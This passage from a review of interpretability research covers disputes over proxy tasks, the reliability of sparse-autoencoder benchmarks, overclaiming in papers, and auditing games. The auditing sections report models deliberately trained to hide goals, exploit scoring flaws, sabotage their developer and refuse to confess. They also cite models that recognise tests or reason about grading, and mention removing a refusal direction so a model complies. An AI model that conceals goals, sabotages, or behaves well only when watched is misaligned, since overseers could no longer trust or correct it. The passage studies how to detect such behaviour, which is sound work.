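Another objection is that the field could stop pursuing understanding. Methods that try to explain a model have to compete with simple baselines that explain nothing. If only projects that beat the baseline continue, work that improves understanding without improving a score will gradually disappear, even if nobody intends it. One commenter on the DeepMind essay thinks much of the safety field has already given up on science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from modest steps, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. They disagree about whether modest improvements reliably add up to lower risk, a question no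 interpretability experiment can settle.

The DeepMind team replies that a task can measure understanding. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, a prediction that could have turned out false. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour, because a latent whose description mentions tests is weaker evidence than a change in how often the model resorts to blackmail. The team also accepts that some people should keep trying to reverse-engineer models completely, as one bet among several.

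The remaining objection is that proxy tasks favour quick results, especially alongside the team's two-week limit on exploration. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. If advanced AI differs greatly from today's language models, much of what researchers learn from these tasks could be useless. The team answers that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current ones, and that much basic interpretability research would not carry over to a new kind of AI either. This is a good answer for people who expect short timelines, though the team concedes that its urgency will not persuade people who are confident of long ones.

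### Are the measurements sound?

Even researchers who agree on an aim need a reliable way to measure progress towards it. Two studies from 2026 checked how well the field measures SAEs.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether SAEs find true concepts. It used artificial activations, each with 768 entries, and built them from 16,384 known directions, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions formed families, as a direction for golden retrievers might be active only when the one for dogs is. Korznikov and colleagues had used artificial data in the same month, but with fewer directions.

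Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each and matched every latent to the true direction closest to it. They scored each latent with

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

where p is the share of the latent's activations that are correct and r is the share of the direction's appearances that it catches. A latent with p = 0.90 and r = 0.86 scores 0.88, which is about the average for the best design, Matryoshka. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions. The probes had learned from correct labels, which the SAEs never saw, so this was not an even contest. It does show that the activations contained the information the SAEs missed.

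Choosing a design by reconstruction alone would have been a mistake, because Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but was poor at finding the true directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, its reconstruction improved and its match with the true directions got worse.

The SAEs fell short in this test even though every concept was a direction. Defenders of SAEs often suggest that real models may not store every concept that way, but this cannot be the only reason SAEs fall short. The SAEs in the test had only a quarter as many latents as there were directions, which encourages them to blend concepts, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs for real models face the same shortage. They also acknowledge that real networks may have kinds of structure that nobody thought to include in the test.

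In May, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, which Chanin had helped create. He ran each measure five times on the same SAE, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and used the artificial data to test whether better SAEs scored higher.

Two of the six measures failed, and both concern what people can do with an SAE. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE's latents for gender. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one profession harms the probe for that profession without harming the others.

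At one setting, targeted probe perturbation gave an average score of 0.094, but single runs could reliably tell two SAEs apart only if their scores differed by at least 0.083. At another setting, both measures fell during training, as if training made an SAE worse. On the artificial data, Chanin included a perfect SAE whose latents matched the true directions exactly. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, ranked that SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

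The other measures had trouble with small differences. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design three times each and compared them on 34 readings, counting each setting of a measure separately. Only seven readings separated the versions with confidence. Four of those measured reconstruction, so only three of the other 30 worked. Designers make this kind of comparison whenever they change one detail of an SAE, and with most of these readings the apparent winner would depend largely on chance.

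The most reliable measure in the audit was probing on the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, so the audit gives no reason to doubt their verdict on SAE probes. It gives more reason to doubt reports that one SAE design is slightly better than another. Reconstruction is the easiest property to measure precisely, but DeepMind's team found it the hardest to interpret. Some of Chanin's figures depend on how he built the artificial data. When he varied the data, the correlation between one measure, spurious correlation removal, and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. That range is a good reason to distrust the measure and to treat any single correlation with caution.

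### Do papers claim more than their evidence supports?

Researchers may also disagree about a result because they read the original claim differently. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of this in 50 interpretability papers, using three levels of claim:

1. Association: a probe can read a concept from the model's activations.
2. Intervention: changing the activations changes the model's output.
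3. Counterfactual: on this particular input, the output would have been different if the activations had been. They also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique at this level.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 picked out 186 claims and rated the level each claim's method could support and the level its wording suggested. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than their method could support.

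That figure measures how often a reader could take the wording to mean more than the experiment showed, so it does not mean that more than half of the claims are wrong. Under the study's rules, "encodes" always belongs to the third level, even when softened to "may encode", and a linear probe belongs to the first. If a researcher trains a probe and writes that a model "encodes" sentiment, her claim has the largest possible gap, but the same experiment would leave no gap if she wrote that sentiment "is decodable" from the model's activations.

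Joshi and colleagues make these points themselves, noting that researchers often use "encodes" loosely to mean "is decodable from" and warning against citing the figure as evidence that findings are untrustworthy. When they stopped counting 12 claims whose gap depended only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. The ratings are also uncertain. Seven language models repeated them, and their agreement on the gaps was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

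Loose wording still makes questions harder to settle. Readers would see the study by Hase and colleagues as a refutation of the early work on fact editing if they took that work to mean that a model stores a fact in one particular layer, but not if they took it to mean only that editing that layer works.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another team tries to find it. The first team knows the goal, so it can check the second team's answer. The game tests both whether people can understand a model and a practical skill, so researchers with either aim have reason to care about the result. The DeepMind team recommends auditing games as proxy tasks.

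Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The DeepMind team admires the study but points out that the auditors' dataset included some of the documents used to train the hidden goal. Some auditors could therefore succeed with what amounted to a clever text search, while auditors of a real model may have no such documents.

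People can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

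Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare auditing tools on more than one hidden goal. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, and then used one of two methods to teach the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

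| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many attempts to make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. Tools that look inside models did less well, and SAEs gave little benefit overall. They helped in one case, where the model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with SAEs, but in 15 with each of two top tools from the table.

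The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On the easiest group, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If one team had tested only the easiest models and another only the hardest, they would have reported opposite conclusions about whether interpretability helps with audits.

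A tool can also score low because of the agent using it. In one case, SAEs surfaced features connected with programming contests, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent did not follow it up. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and more capable models may make better use of the same evidence.

Some games more closely resemble an audit before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. With help from an AI agent, the auditor classified all five correctly, while the agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. This was an easy version of the problem because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

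### Behaviour that nobody planted

A tool that finds planted behaviour may not explain behaviour that arises by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* They had an AI agent search for strange responses from ordinary models and edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

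Karvonen and colleagues then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. The predictor could read the conversation, and in some trials it could also use one of three interpretability tools: SAEs, activation oracles (which answer questions about a model's activations), or natural language autoencoders (which describe activations in ordinary sentences). All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

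The tools' output often mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for 0.6%.

This is a negative result for one task, and people can dispute whether it is the right one. Karvonen and colleagues accept that predicting the effect of an edit has no value in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit. The conversation may also have already contained most of the useful clues. The tools could still help an auditor who does not yet know what to look for.

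*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports that natural language autoencoders are common in audits before release. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, they helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to be thinking about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. The paper introduces new evaluations designed to match what auditors do. Researchers were therefore already using the tool while they were still working out how to measure its usefulness.

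### Today's models and later ones

All of these tests use models that already exist. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the way they trained their models may leave clear traces, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than problems that develop more gradually. They also do not know which of their models best resembles the future systems that people worry about. This matters because the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

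More capable models might also hide their aims better, or recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. Researchers can train current models to do some of this, as Treutlein and colleagues suggest for future games. They can also test tools on many kinds of models and check whether the same tools keep performing best across generations. A consistent record would be good evidence, but the next generation could still surprise researchers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it recognised Anthropic's tests.
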